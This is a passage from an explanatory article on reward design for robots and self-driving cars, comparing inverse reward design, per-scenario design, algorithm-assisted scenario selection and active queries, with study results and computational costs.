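Lavaland is a favourable test for cautious planning because lava covers only 5% of each map, so the robot can usually go around it. If snow covers a whole city, a car that has never driven in snow has no familiar route. If it avoids snow as the robot avoids lava, it will stay parked, which may be right on the first day but would not be useful for a whole winter.

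The designer forgot to set the pavement weight and now has to choose an upper limit for it. The car's caution also depends on that limit. If the limit is 10 per metre, the car would wait up to 102 seconds rather than drive 10 metres on the pavement. If the limit is 1,000 per metre, it would wait almost three hours.

A planner can use a less cautious rule than planning for the worst case. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests one on a small grid where one tile of unknown reward lies between the agent and its goal. When the agent planned with the average reward, crossing the tile had a value of 8.0 and going around it 5.2, so the agent crossed. When it subtracted two standard deviations from the average, the value of crossing fell to 2.7 and it went around. The value of going around should have changed little, because the rewards of the other tiles were almost certain.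 If so, the agent would switch routes when it subtracted about one standard deviation, and a designer could make it more or less cautious by subtracting more or less than that.

The method also relies on the function having roughly the right form. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use only weighted sums. They note that if the robot saw each terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of those colours would express what the designer wants. A wrong form can also make the inference overconfident. Mindermann and colleagues simulated a designer whose true reward included interactions between features, and ran the inference as if the reward were a plain weighted sum. The posterior became very certain, but the choices in new environments were poor. Worst-case planning would not have helped much, because the posterior had little uncertainty left to guard against.

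Finally, the simple formula for designer errors assumes that mistakes are independent, but real designers often make the same mistake repeatedly, as most of the experts in the Hungry Thirsty study did when they rated each state on its own. The Lavaland study used no human designers, so it provides no evidence on how well the formula fits people's mistakes.

### One function for each scenario

Inverse reward design still requires the designer to write a single function that works in every scenario tested, and writing it can be the most frustrating part of tuning. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) proposes independent design, in which the designer writes a separate function for each scenario and inference then combines them.

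The method treats each function as separate evidence about one set of intended weights, so the likelihoods multiply:

P(w | v1, ..., vn) ∝ P(v1 | w) · ... · P(vn | w) · P(w)

Suppose the designer tunes the weight for the parked-car scenario alone and stops at a = 1, then tunes it for the pedestrian scenario alone and stops at a = 60. Neither weight works in both scenarios, but each gives the right behaviour in the scenario it was tuned for, and the method uses only that behaviour. With the same four possible weights and β = 1, the posterior is the same as in the earlier table. Its average is about 22, which works in both scenarios.

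Ratner and colleagues plan with this average instead of the worst case, so their robot is not especially cautious about new features. They aimed to make the designer's work easier.

They ran two main studies with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In the first, 30 people used sliders to set terrain weights for five grid maps. In the second, 60 people tuned a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Everyone used both methods, tuning one function for all the scenarios and also a separate function for each. The researchers then tested the results in new environments by measuring regret, which is how much true reward the robot loses compared with the best possible behaviour.

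They then ran three studies on the grid maps, varying the number and difficulty of the scenarios. The table gives the average reductions from independent design.

| | Two main studies | Three follow-up studies |
|---|---|---|
| Less time spent designing | 51.4% | 25.7% |
| Less regret in new environments | 69.8% | 43.6% |

The second column is a better guide to what a designer could expect, because it covers a wider range of problems. The inference accounts for only part of the gain in quality. When Ratner and colleagues also treated the single joint function as evidence, its results on the grid maps improved, but independent design still had lower regret.

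The follow-up studies also found conditions where the advantage shrank or disappeared:

- **Features in each scenario.** Independent design did better when each map had three or four of the five terrains. With two terrains both methods were easy, and with all five the designer had to balance every weight at once anyway.
- **Number of scenarios.** It saved a significant amount of time with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine. Regret was lower across all these numbers.
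- **Difficulty of each scenario.** When only a few weight settings worked in each map, the reduction in regret was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

Maps where few weight settings work are harder to tune, but they narrow down the intended weights more, and regret was lower after people had tuned on them. Tuning on an easy scenario can therefore save the designer time but leave a wide range of possible weights.

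In all these studies, the researchers showed participants the desired trajectory. A real designer has to decide what the right behaviour is, which may take longer than moving the sliders. The designer should also run the combined function in every original scenario, because the average of the posterior does not always work in each one.

### Letting software choose the next scenario

In both methods, the designer chooses the scenarios. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses an algorithm to find new ones. The designer writes a function for a few scenarios, and the algorithm proposes a new scenario in which plausible functions disagree. The designer revises the function, or writes a separate one for the new scenario, and the process repeats.

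The algorithm picks the scenario with the highest expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the designer's answer

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 1 bit for two equally likely possibilities and 0 when one of them is certain. In the example with four possible weights, the car squeezes past the cyclist if the weight is 1 or 10 and waits if it is 30 or 60. The weights 1 and 10 have a total probability of 46.5%, so the cyclist scenario provides almost 1 bit of information if the designer always answers correctly. For the pedestrian who stood closer to the road, only the weight of 1 leads to a different choice, and its probability is 3.7%. That scenario provides about 0.23 bits, so the algorithm proposes the cyclist scenario.

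He and Dragan tested this in a simple driving simulator, where a car had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones. The cost function had six terms, for speed, control effort, lane position, other cars, obstacles and the edge of the road. They compared choosing the next scenario by information gain, choosing it at random and choosing the hardest one. They measured difficulty by adding up 1/distance for each car and cone, so crowded scenes counted as hardest.

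With a simulated designer, choosing scenarios by information gain led to lower regret than either alternative. Some of the most useful scenarios looked easy, such as one where the road was almost empty but the current cost function made the car crash. The hardest-case rule kept proposing similar crowded scenes, which often caused no failure, probably because the designer had already fixed such problems in earlier rounds.

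They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design functions over four rounds with each method. No true reward existed for these designs, so they counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions, speeding and uncomfortable movements. Functions from the information-gain method caused the fewest violations on average in the final test scenarios. The experts also rated the car's behaviour as worse in the scenarios this method proposed than in the hardest cases, so the proposals did reveal faults. Some were near misses that broke none of the seven rules, so a search for rule violations would not have found them.

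The final scenarios placed the other cars in a narrower range around the planner's car than the development scenarios did. The test therefore shows that the algorithm chooses well from a known range, but gives no evidence about scenarios outside it. He and Dragan acknowledge that the method works best when the development set includes everything the robot will meet, and that how to obtain a realistic set is still an open problem.

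A missing feature is another difficulty. If none of the plausible functions has a term that responds to a power cable on the road, they will not differ in how they treat the cable, and the algorithm will have no basis for proposing that scenario. If the designer happens to notice the gap, the method can add a feature and recalculate the posterior from all the earlier answers.

### Asking smaller questions

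The flight-booking example from Mindermann and colleagues used a third kind of help, in which the algorithm keeps the scenario fixed and chooses which set of functions the designer may compare. It selects these sets by information gain too. If the set is a short list, the designer can look at the behaviour each function produces and pick the best. In another version, the algorithm fixes most of the weights and the designer sets the remaining one or few, which could be done with sliders.

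In simulations with 20 features, asking the designer well-chosen questions led to much better choices in new environments than asking random ones. Building a question by adding one function at a time worked as well as searching 10,000 random questions, and was much faster. The designer could also answer using simple weighted sums while the algorithm inferred a more complicated reward, as long as the algorithm allowed for one.

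All the answers came from a simulated designer, so it is unclear how accurately people would answer. The questions also cannot reveal the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment, such as lava in Alice's case.

### Use on larger systems

Since 2024, no one appears to have published a test of inverse reward design, independent design or assisted design on a full-scale self-driving system. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) says that inverse reward design has limited use in complex scenarios because it requires a lot of computation and relies on simplified assumptions.

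Proposing a scenario takes a lot of computation because the method has to plan again for each possible cost function. He and Dragan consider 500 sets of weights in 64 candidate scenarios, which makes 32,000 planning problems. Their simplified simulator solves these in about four minutes. In reinforcement learning, a new function can require training a new agent. Training a Gran Turismo agent takes about ten days, so training 32,000 one after another would take almost 900 years. An agent that works with many rewards might avoid most of this training, but He and Dragan leave combining their method with reinforcement learning as an open question.

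Some recent work still infers weights, but from evidence that takes less computation to use. In *QuickLAP* by Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), a person corrects a robot while it is moving and explains the correction in words. A turn of the steering wheel near a construction zone could mean that the driver wants to avoid the zone, change lanes or stay close to a puddle. If the driver also says "Stay far from the cones!", a language model identifies the relevant feature and estimates how much its weight should change. A formula then combines this estimate with the physical correction, so the system doesn't have to plan for thousands of alternatives. In simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, the error in the inferred weights was over 70% lower than with physical corrections alone or simpler ways of combining the two. The method is fast enough to use while driving, but the person has to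 be present when the car makes the mistake.

The methods require different work from the designer:

| Method | What the designer does | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Notices each failure and adds or changes a term | Failures that do little harm |
| Inverse reward design | Writes one function and records the scenarios it was for | A range of plausible weights and a safe fallback |
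| Independent design | Writes a function for each scenario | Scenarios that are simpler separately than together |
| Assisted design | Revises the function for each proposed scenario | A simulator that covers the scenarios in use |
| Active queries | Compares a few functions or sets a few weights | Training scenarios that contain every important feature |

For a team with a fast planner and a good simulator, assisted design seems the most useful of these methods. It exposes failures before release and still produces an ordinary function that people can inspect. Inverse reward design is better suited to the scenarios that remain, if the car can stop or ask for help without creating a new danger. A team that needs days to train each agent will probably keep relying on patches, because the planning that the other methods require would take too long.
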